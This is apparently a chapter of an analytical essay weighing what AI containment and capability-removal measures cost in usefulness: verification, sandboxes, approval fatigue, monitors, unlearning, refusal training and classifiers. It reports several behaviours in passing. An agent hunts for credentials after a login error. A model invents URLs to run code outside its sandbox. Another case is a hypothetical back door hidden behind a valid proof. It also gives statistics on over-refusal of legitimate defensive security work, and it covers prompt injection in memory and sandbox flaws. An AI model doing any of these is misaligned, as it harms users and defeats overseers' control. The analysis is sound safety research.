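Few companies would pay for a certified theorem, but they do pay for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work has historically taken years of expert effort. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

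The proofs grew out of fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every input up to a certain size, while a fuzz test covers only the inputs tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 points at which tests enter the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the proofs' total length as about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 processor instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

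Once a checker has accepted a theorem, people can use it without reading the proof, so the proof can stay in confinement with the AI. Software has to leave confinement to be used, and a running program can do anything that its proven properties don't rule out. For example, an AI could plant a back door in a program and attach a valid proof that the program never crashes.

These examples show that very valuable results can pass through a narrow channel. None of the AI systems ran as a sealed oracle, though, so a sealed system might not have been able to do the same work. Lean and Mathlib run without an internet connection, so a confined model could still test its proofs as it worked. It might do worse without new papers to consult or a mathematician to steer it.

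The channel also tends to widen after the answer arrives. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the Riemann proof, and many of them value those ideas more than the verdict. To learn the ideas, people have to read what the AI wrote, and the proof checker does not protect them from being influenced by that text.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to turn cheap checking into a general way of using powerful AI. The original plan for its £59 million programme, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was to keep a general-purpose system behind a "gatekeeper" and release only narrow products with proofs attached. For an electricity grid, the procedure would go roughly like this:

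1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They specify what they will accept, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing.
3. The AI produces a program to control the grid, and a certificate that the program meets the specification.
4. A small trusted checker examines the certificate, and the gatekeeper releases the program only if it passes.

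The customer gets a grid controller and never deals with the AI that designed it. *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis published in May 2026 by the programme's director, Nora Ammann, explains what a certificate can look like when a complete proof would be impractically long. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until a system settles, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a quantity for a complicated system can be very hard, but confirming that a proposed one keeps falling is much easier, so the AI can do the search while the checker stays small.

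ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. In November 2025 it dropped a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the task. ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and moved the £18 million to mathematical tools. It also cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids. Its eight cybersecurity projects, costing £22 million, will now test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

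ARIA gave up on the gatekeeper as the normal route to powerful AI, but not because the proofs had failed, and it increased its spending on them. The plan had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A customer who can use a powerful model directly has less reason to wait for a version that supplies only certified products. This supports the fourth premise of the "safe but useless" argument, about competition, rather than the first.

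### Errors in the specification

A proof guarantees only what its specification covers. In an example from Xena, two lines of Lean look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement and somebody will eventually ask why. A statement that is true but too weak is harder to notice, because it can still be proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena estimates that the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

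Specifications can also be long. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. That leaves people much more to read than the Riemann hypothesis does. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

Commercial software is harder to specify than mathematics. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Alperen Keles (2026) compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because engineers can define what the engine should do but no formula describes a comfortable seat. Keles wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of speaking of "formally verified software". Even the proofs about the 123 libraries rely on models of the processor and Linux that could be wrong.

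Many serious faults also don't cause crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same refund code twice. The program runs normally, so automated tools rarely detect the bug. Someone could prove that the shop never pays a refund twice, but only after thinking to write that rule down. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification services, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions.

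### Work that needs a test or a trial

Nobody has a complete mathematical model of the human body, so researchers can't prove that a drug will cure people and have to test it. Claude can already design proteins meant to attach to a chosen target in the body, an early step towards a drug. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says that more than 5,000 designs will be tested in the laboratory for a protein design competition. These tests show whether a protein attaches to its target, but clinical trials are still needed to find out whether it is safe and effective in patients.

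Tests also let some bad answers through, which matters more when the source is unreliable. Suppose a test passes every good answer and 1% of bad ones. If 90% of the answers submitted are good, about one accepted answer in 900 is bad, but if only 5% are good, about one in six is bad. A hostile AI that understood the test could get more bad answers accepted by designing them to pass. A sound proof checker avoids this problem because it passes no invalid proofs.

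A business plan is even harder to check. A company can check the arithmetic and some of the facts, but it finds out whether the plan works by following it, and even then it will not know how a rejected plan would have done. The same is true of a government policy, whose effects may take decades to appear and may be impossible to reverse. Buyers of such advice pay mostly for the adviser's judgement, so they have little reason to buy it from an adviser they don't trust.

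The table sorts six kinds of paid work from the cheapest to check to the most expensive. The ranking is approximate.

| Work | How the buyer can check it | Cost of checking | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a precisely stated theorem | Run a proof checker | Minutes to hours of computing | A statement that is too weak or means something else |
| Proof that a program never crashes | Run a proof checker | Computing, plus expert review of the specification | Logic bugs, back doors and errors in the model of the machine |
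| Making an existing program faster | Time both versions and compare their outputs | Usually modest | Differences on inputs nobody tried |
| Summary of a contract | Read the contract | Close to the cost of writing the summary | Whatever the reader overlooks |
| Drug candidate | Laboratory tests, then clinical trials | Very high, over years | Rare or delayed side effects |
| Business plan or public policy | Carry it out | The whole stake | What the alternatives would have achieved |

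An answer can be easy to check but not worth checking. For example, a lawyer who has to read the whole contract to verify the summary saves hardly any time. Spot checks are faster, but they work best when the writer is honest and makes mistakes at random. Confinement therefore costs least where the check is reliable and takes much less time than the work, as in the first three rows.

The share of AI's market value that lies in those rows is uncertain. The forum post's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars combines mathematics and drugs, which are at opposite ends of the table. Ammann expects benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year from applications such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. If each application were worth that much, about a thousand would be needed to reach the bottom of the forum post's range. Sales figures by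 industry would not resolve the uncertainty, because a single software company may want a proof that its code is free of memory errors, a faster version of an old program and advice on what to build next. A confined, untrusted AI could supply the first two, but the company would have little reason to take its advice.

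## What is lost by limiting access and requiring approval

Most paid work can't be verified by an automatic checker the way a proof can. An assistant that handles customer accounts has to read them, and usually has to change them. The second premise of the "safe but useless" argument, that restrictions remove useful effects along with dangerous ones, is more plausible for such work than for proofs. But access comes in several forms, and a developer can withhold one while granting the others.

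### Five limits and the work they rule out

An agent without a network connection can't look up today's exchange rate, answer an email or install a software library that nobody downloaded beforehand. Its information also goes out of date. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has training data up to June of that year, so an offline copy would have no information about later events unless somebody supplied it in a file.

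A good deal of programming and office work needs no internet connection, though. In the ProgramBench test, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and, without using the internet, has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's programs passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on the offline part, including credit for partly finished tasks.

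Without lasting files, an agent starts each session with an empty disk. It can still write a report or analyse a spreadsheet in one sitting, but it can't pick up a project where it stopped yesterday, remember a customer's preferences or compare this week's figures with last week's. A user can save the files and upload them again, but this is a nuisance for one document and impractical for a large project. The limit does have a safety benefit. Anthropic warns that if an attacker's hidden instruction gets into an agent's saved memory, the agent will load it again every time it starts.

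An agent with read-only access can find the errors in a customer database but can't correct them. Zapier's AutomationBench tests agents on clerical work in a simulated company with 47 applications. An agent passes a task only if it leaves the applications in the right state, for example with every customer record correctly updated. Fable 5.1 passed 31.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 41.4%. A read-only agent would fail practically all of them, although it could still draft the updates for a clerk to enter.

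A developer can choose an intermediate setting, such as letting the agent edit a copy of the data, or add and change files without deleting any. Claude Code's automatic approval mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers keep old versions and can undo the changes. Restricting an agent's write access may also let a company use it in more places. Anthropic's engineers say that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that writes to the live system.

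Without credentials, an agent can't act in its user's name, which seems to rule out sending messages, making payments and publishing code. It often doesn't, because another program can hold the credentials and use them on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes how this works in the cloud version of Claude Code:

1. The agent asks to upload its code, using a limited credential that works only with an intermediary program outside the sandbox.
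2. The intermediary checks the credential and the request, including whether the code is going to the branch of the project that the user chose.
3. If the request passes, the intermediary attaches the user's real credential and forwards it to GitHub.

The agent can upload its work without holding a password that would let it do anything else. This matters because agents go looking for passwords. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings and configuration files for other credentials.

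Requiring a person to approve each action rules out work that is too fast for a person to follow and work that continues when nobody is there, though it doesn't rule out any particular kind of action. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model takes an average of 44 minutes on the tasks in the company's benchmark index. A person approving every action would have to be available the whole time. On FrontierSWE, a set of very long engineering tasks, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours.

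### Amdahl's law

Approval also limits how much a user gains from a faster AI. Amdahl's law describes this limit for any process in which only some steps speed up.

Suppose a task takes time *T*. A person's review takes up a fraction *h* of it, and the AI's work takes up the rest, 1 − *h*. If the AI becomes *s* times faster and the person does not, the task now takes:

*T* × (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

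Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, (1 − *h*)/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/*h* but never exceeds it. If review takes up half of the original time, the limit is 2.

For example, suppose a one-hour task consists of 30 minutes of AI work and 30 minutes of review. With an AI twice as fast, the task would take 45 minutes. With one ten times as fast, it would take 33, and with one that answers instantly, 30. Customers can already pay twice the price for a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That mode would cut the AI's part of this task to 12 minutes at best and the whole task to 42, so the customer would pay double for the AI and get the work done 1.43 times as fast.

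The supervised system does worse when compared with an unsupervised rival. When both AIs are slow, skipping the review cuts the hour to 30 minutes, so the rival is twice as fast. When both are ten times faster, the rival takes 3 minutes and the supervised system takes 33, so the rival is 11 times as fast. In general, if review initially takes half the time and both AIs become *s* times faster, the rival is 1 + *s* times as fast. The speed disadvantage of step-by-step approval therefore grows with every improvement in the AI's speed. This is good evidence for the second premise and for the fourth, about competition.

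Gwern applies the same law to high-frequency trading, where a firm would be at a crippling disadvantage if a person caused half the delay in each decision. He says this is why firms keep few people in the process, and why people may be unable to work out what has gone wrong before losses mount. He gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned in 2012. Both speed and the chance to stop a bad trade were valuable to such firms.

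The law assumes that the AI waits while a person reviews its work, but the AI doesn't have to. In OpenAI's programming product, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask its user a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, though it waits before consequential decisions. A person can also review one agent's work while other agents carry on. Both arrangements shorten the wait without reducing the amount of work for the reviewer. At 30 minutes of review per task, one person can approve 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents the company runs. To get past that limit, the company has to review less or make each review quicker.

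### Approval fatigue

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing one, running a command or using the network. Anthropic reports in its May 2026 account of containment that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each as they saw more of them. This "approval fatigue" made reviews quicker but less careful, and it appeared within weeks.

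Users who approved 93% of requests were not necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions users approved. But even if every decision was correct, users were interrupted about 14 times for each action they refused. If they also stopped reading the requests, the interruptions added little safety.

Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often while it was working. They seem to have stopped checking individual steps and started watching for signs of trouble. Noticing trouble takes enough technical knowledge, and Anthropic expects it to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

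Claude Code's automatic mode uses another AI model to handle most approvals. Anthropic measured the trade-off between safety and interruption in this mode. The first stage is a quick filter that tends to block when in doubt. Used alone, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, in which the agent did more than its user had authorised. A second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. With both stages, the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overeager ones.

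Anthropic chose the second arrangement, accepting more than twice as many misses to avoid most of the interruptions. The 17% is uncertain because the figures for overeager actions are based on only 52 actions, while those for harmless actions are based on 10,000 real ones. A mistaken block does little harm because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The system stops and calls a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic advises against using the mode in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

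### A container on a server and a sandbox on the user's machine

Instead of requiring approval for each action, a developer can decide in advance which files and addresses an agent may use, and let it use those freely. Two of Anthropic's products do this in different ways.

In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container, a lightweight isolated environment. A user can upload a spreadsheet, have Claude write a program to analyse it, and download the resulting chart. The program cannot access the user's computer, and the container's files last only for the session. Anthropic says this keeps both the possible damage and the "ceiling on what Claude can do" low.

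Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine. It can open a large existing project, change dozens of files, run the project's tests and return to the same files the next day. Anthropic says coding agents have limited usefulness without access to the user's files, command line and network. After the trouble with approvals, Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks network access except to addresses the user allows.

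Limits on files and on the network depend on each other. With an open network, a hijacked agent could send the user's secret keys to an attacker. If it could change any file on the computer, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

| | claude.ai container | Claude Code sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer |
| Files available | Those in the current session | The user's files, with changes limited to the project folder |
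| Work kept between sessions | None in the container | The whole project |
| Delay from isolation | Starting a container | Very little |
| What the user must understand | Nothing about commands | Commands that need an exception |
| What a contained failure can damage | The container on the server | The project folder |

The container requires less from users, but an agent inside it can do less for them. Anthropic also had to do more conventional security work before launch, because a failure in the container could affect its own servers or other customers. The agent remains much more useful in the sandbox, where the main drawback is that the user has to judge the exceptions. That is reasonable for programmers, who can usually understand a command. Anthropic chose a virtual machine instead for Claude Cowork, which is meant for other office workers.

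The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. In the one-hour example, if every request takes the same time to review, the user's review time would fall from 30 minutes to about 5, and the task would take about 35 minutes. The upper limit on the speed-up, compared with the original hour, would rise from 2 times to 12.5 times. Anthropic did not measure time saved, so these figures are only an illustration.

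A firm boundary can thus make an agent more useful. If the worst it can do is spoil a folder that the user has backed up, nobody has to watch it. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended without asking for approvals. A programmer can then leave it working overnight, which would be foolish on an unprotected machine and impossible if the agent had to wait for approval at every step.

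The gain is relative to an agent that asks permission. Claude Code also has a setting that skips all permission requests without adding a sandbox, which lets the agent do everything a sandboxed agent can and more. Anthropic also calls sandboxing "high-maintenance", since users have to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation. A company that would never let an agent run unprotected should compare the sandbox with approvals, and the sandbox is more convenient and probably safer, while a company willing to take the risk would see the sandbox as a limitation.

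Claude Code's sandbox is also a weaker boundary than its name suggests. A program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a command can run outside if a hidden instruction persuades the agent or a tired user approves it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, the attacker put a command in the project's settings file, and Claude Code ran it while starting up. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading the settings, which didn't make the agent any less useful.

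### The same model with and without tools

Benchmarks test the second premise more directly, because developers sometimes give a model the same questions with and without tools. Anthropic did this on five tests with the September 2026 model at its highest effort setting. The first four rows are for Fable 5.1, and the last is for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with fewer safeguards.

| Test | Tools added | Score without tools | Score with tools |
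|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects | Web search, web pages and code | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Chartography: 100 tasks on reading specialised charts | Code and image cropping | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD: writing code that reproduces a pictured machine part | Code and image cropping | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf: 100 professional tasks on long documents | Code and image cropping | 85.4% | 85.1% |
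| ArXivMath: 49 problems from recent research | Not specified | 91.3% | 93.9% |

The BenchCAD score measures how much the model's shape overlaps with the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Anthropic used 1,000 of the benchmark's 17,900 parts.

Tools roughly doubled the scores on charts and machine parts. With them, the model could enlarge the relevant corner of a chart, or draw the part it had designed and compare the drawing with the original. Tools made no real difference on long documents, and the gain in mathematics was little more than one problem out of 49.

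The tools behind the two largest gains are harmless. A container that holds an image, some standard software libraries and a program for cropping pictures doesn't need an internet connection, credentials or access to the user's other files. Removing every tool would cut this model's score on those tests by about half, but sealing the container should not lower it. A developer who wants a safe system therefore has good reason to keep the tools and restrict what they can access.

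The only test of the five known to include web access shows a gain of 4.1 percentage points, which also includes the effect of running code. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained more on the same test, rising from 49.8% to 57.9% according to figures collected by R&D World (2026). Tools let Opus 4.8 correctly answer about 16% of the questions it would otherwise have missed, compared with about 10% for Fable 5.1. A more knowledgeable model has less to look up, but newer models do not gain less from every tool. On BenchCAD, Fable 5.1 gained more from tools than the older Fable 5 did.

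Some of the benefit of web access may come from cheating, because answers to published exams end up online. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss this exam and has another model review the transcripts for copied answers. Anthropic (2026) lowered an earlier model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection found three more cases. The correction covers only the cheating that Anthropic found.

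Anthropic also restricted the web access itself, letting the model open only pages whose addresses had already appeared in its search results or on other pages it had read. In earlier testing, Anthropic had found that a model free to make up addresses could use public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox. The 65.0% is therefore the score of a partly contained system. The model might have scored even higher with unrestricted access, but Anthropic did not report a score for that setup.

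### From benchmark scores to economic value

Web access may be worth more than a small gap on an exam suggests. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that a quick internet search would not answer and that contain everything a reader needs. An employee's tasks are rarely like that. For example, an agent asked to report on a competitor's new prices has to find those prices, and it may be unable to start if it is offline.

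A large gap in scores can also overstate what is lost. A read-only agent would score zero on AutomationBench even if it prepared the updates correctly. But if a clerk could accept those updates with one click, the company might keep most of the savings.

Small losses in reliability can add up over a long job. Suppose an agent must get 20 steps right, and errors in one step don't affect the others. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 82% of jobs. If losing a tool lowers that to 97%, it completes only 54%. Real work often requires getting many things right at once. On a benchmark of legal tasks, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the grading criteria on average, but met all of them in only 19.1% of tasks. A law firm that had to correct the remaining errors might still save time, but it could not send the documents straight to clients.

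Scores also don't measure what an answer costs. Anthropic found that letting a model crop and analyse an image with code can be considerably cheaper than having it think for longer. Removing a tool could therefore make the work more expensive even if the score stays the same.

The test closest to paid work in Anthropic's report is GDPval-AA, in which judges compare the documents, slides and spreadsheets that models produce for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Every model has a command line and a web browser, and Anthropic gives no scores without them. To estimate how much money each limit on access loses, researchers would have to run the same agent on such tasks with one kind of access removed at a time, and weight the results by what employers pay for the work.

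## What is lost by removing capabilities from the model

Restricting a model's access leaves its abilities intact, so the model can do harm if it ever gains that access. Removing a dangerous ability avoids this problem, but customers may be paying for the same ability. A model that can find software flaws for developers to fix can also find them for attackers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, describes this as a central dilemma of AI security. Similarly, the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

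A task that looks harmless can also require a dangerous ability. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an AI whose only job is to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. It would only talk, but to persuade wary politicians it would have to predict their reactions in detail and plan around them. It could do the same to its operators. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting otherwise to expecting an AI trained to drive red cars to be unable to drive blue ones.

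Their argument is about general reasoning and is weaker for specific facts, since a model can reason well without knowing how a particular virus spreads. Even so, *Gradient Routing* (2024) warns that removing one ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, whatever method developers use. Researchers have measured this damage mostly in biology and medicine.

### Filtering the training data

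The most direct method is to remove texts about a dangerous subject before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents had too few to need a closer look.
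3. A small classifier read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to contain dangerous material.
4. The researchers discarded the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a model on what was left.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the dangerous subject. The researchers found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as the training.

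Some of the discarded text was harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of those it flagged were hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduced this loss by filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words). If an article about growing vegetables mentions *E. coli* once, their method hides that passage and keeps the rest of the article.

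The researchers removed medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. An unfiltered model could match its grasp of medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, which an unfiltered model could match with about one thirtieth of the computing. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

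Filtering causes no wrongful refusals, but the model may give bad answers about the removed subject. One of Rathi and Radford's models wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". This was a success in the experiment, but a company that removed medicine from a commercial product would disappoint users who asked about a symptom. Studies of filtering usually measure how much it harms performance on other subjects, but a developer also has to count the legitimate uses of the subject being removed.

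### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model without repeating the expensive initial training. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), uses two collections of text, one about the subject to forget and one about everything else. Further training pushes the model's internal calculations in a random direction when it processes the first collection, and keeps them close to what they were before when it processes the second. The model should then perform poorly only on the forbidden subject.

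In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried nine unlearning methods on three recent models whose weights anyone can download. They tested hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. On Qwen3.5, the unlearning method RMU lowered the biology score from 83.2% to 44.1% and left the score on MMLU, a broad exam, at 82.4%. On Gemma 4, it lowered the biology score further, from 78.9% to 29.2%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 74.3% to 70.0%.

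Other methods did far more damage. When the researchers targeted cybersecurity, five of the nine methods cut at least one general score by more than half on all three models. One of them lowered Qwen3.5's score on school mathematics problems from 85.8% to zero but left it with an MMLU score of 78.6%, so a developer who checked only that broad exam would have missed the damage.

Further training also tends to undo unlearning. Jin and colleagues gave the models ordinary further training, as a customer might to adapt a model, without any life-science material. Qwen3.5's biology score, which was 44.1% after RMU, rose back to 78.3%. RMU may do little harm to general skills partly because it hides knowledge instead of removing it. The rebound matters less to a company that keeps the model on its own servers and can apply unlearning last.

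*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with suppression during initial training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text, which adds about 2% to the number of steps. The table shows how much worse a model of about one billion parameters was at predicting correct answers than an unfiltered model. Higher numbers mean more damage.

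| Method | Medicine (to be removed) | Biology (to be kept) | General subjects (to be kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Filtering documents did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, and DETER did about a seventh as much to biology as to medicine. Better methods can therefore reduce the loss in neighbouring subjects, though none of the four avoided it. DETER's effect is also harder to reverse than the other three methods' effects. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the ratios may differ in larger models.

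### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, developers collect harmful and harmless requests, choose the response they want to each, and train the model to respond similarly to new requests. The model keeps the knowledge it would need to answer the requests it refuses. Refusal training doesn't add a separate checking program, so no extra computing is needed to run one when people use the model. The main drawback for customers is that the model sometimes refuses harmless requests.

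*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests for legitimate defensive work from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

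Refusal rates varied widely between tasks. The models refused none of the requests to analyse logs, but 34.3% of those to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of those to make a system more secure. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", which defenders can hardly avoid, compared with 11.2% of other requests.

Students who said they were authorised were refused more often (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models treated such statements as a sign of risk, since attackers often make the same claim falsely. A model with access only to the conversation cannot check whether the claim is true.

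These rates are probably out of date for current models. The dataset also contains no requests from attackers, so the study measured how much refusals hindered defenders but not how much harm the refusals prevented.

### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program, usually much smaller than the main model, that screens conversations and blocks some of them. Anthropic builds its "constitutional classifiers" in four steps:

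1. Developers write a constitution, which in this case is a set of rules about what content is allowed.
2. They use a language model to generate example conversations that follow or break the rules.
3. They train a classifier on the examples and choose the score at which it will block a conversation.
4. In use, the classifier checks the request, and then the answer as the model writes it.

The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing needed for later versions, which block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

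| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Share of customer traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| First check reuses the main model's own calculations | 3.5% | 0.050% |

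The large saving in the last row comes from a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already calculated. For one mid-sized model, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe passed about 5.5% of customer traffic to a full classifier. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the newest adds less than 1%. In adversarial testing, serious failures per query fell by almost three quarters between the first row and the last.

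The newest design refused one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably right, but the wrongful ones may fall on a small group of people. If one request in 200 is about science close to the forbidden subjects, and all the refusals fall on those requests, the people making those requests would be refused 10% of the time.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless and low-risk requests as a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected to block many queries wrongly, but thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The restriction also let it offer the model to customers in other fields.

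Security researchers complained at once about the limits on Anthropic's Fable. In the Ukrainian-language report *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, Сизов (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said that Fable refused even to read a blog post if it had some connection with security. Matt Suiche, who works at a security start-up, found that a request for secure code could trigger a block. But he also defended the strict launch, arguing in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that it is better to catch too much at first and relax the limits over time.

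Requests blocked on Fable 5 went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users lost the difference between the two models' answers, which may be small for a student's biology question and large for difficult research. Anthropic later reduced wrongful blocks on harmless biology questions by 85%, according to a short news item, *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biosecurity Guardrails, Reducing False Positives by 85%*. Much of the original loss therefore came from an imprecise classifier rather than a real overlap between harmless and dangerous biology.

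### Storing an ability in a separable part of the network

Unlearning is difficult partly because a network's knowledge of a subject is normally spread across its parameters. *Gradient Routing* proposed controlling which parameters each training text can change, so that knowledge of one subject collects in a part of the network that developers can later delete.

Shilov and colleagues tested a version of this on a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved about 2–3% of each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved part. For a sample of other articles, they switched that part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

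After biology was removed from the model, it did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. Its general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it did worse than a model trained without biology articles, but better than one trained without articles on biology or those three subjects.

The method also works well despite labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The part of the network they kept learned only as much Spanish from these as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

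Roland and colleagues gave each sensitive subject its own module that developers can switch on or off. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. One training run yields all 16 combinations of active modules, while data filtering would need a separate run for each.

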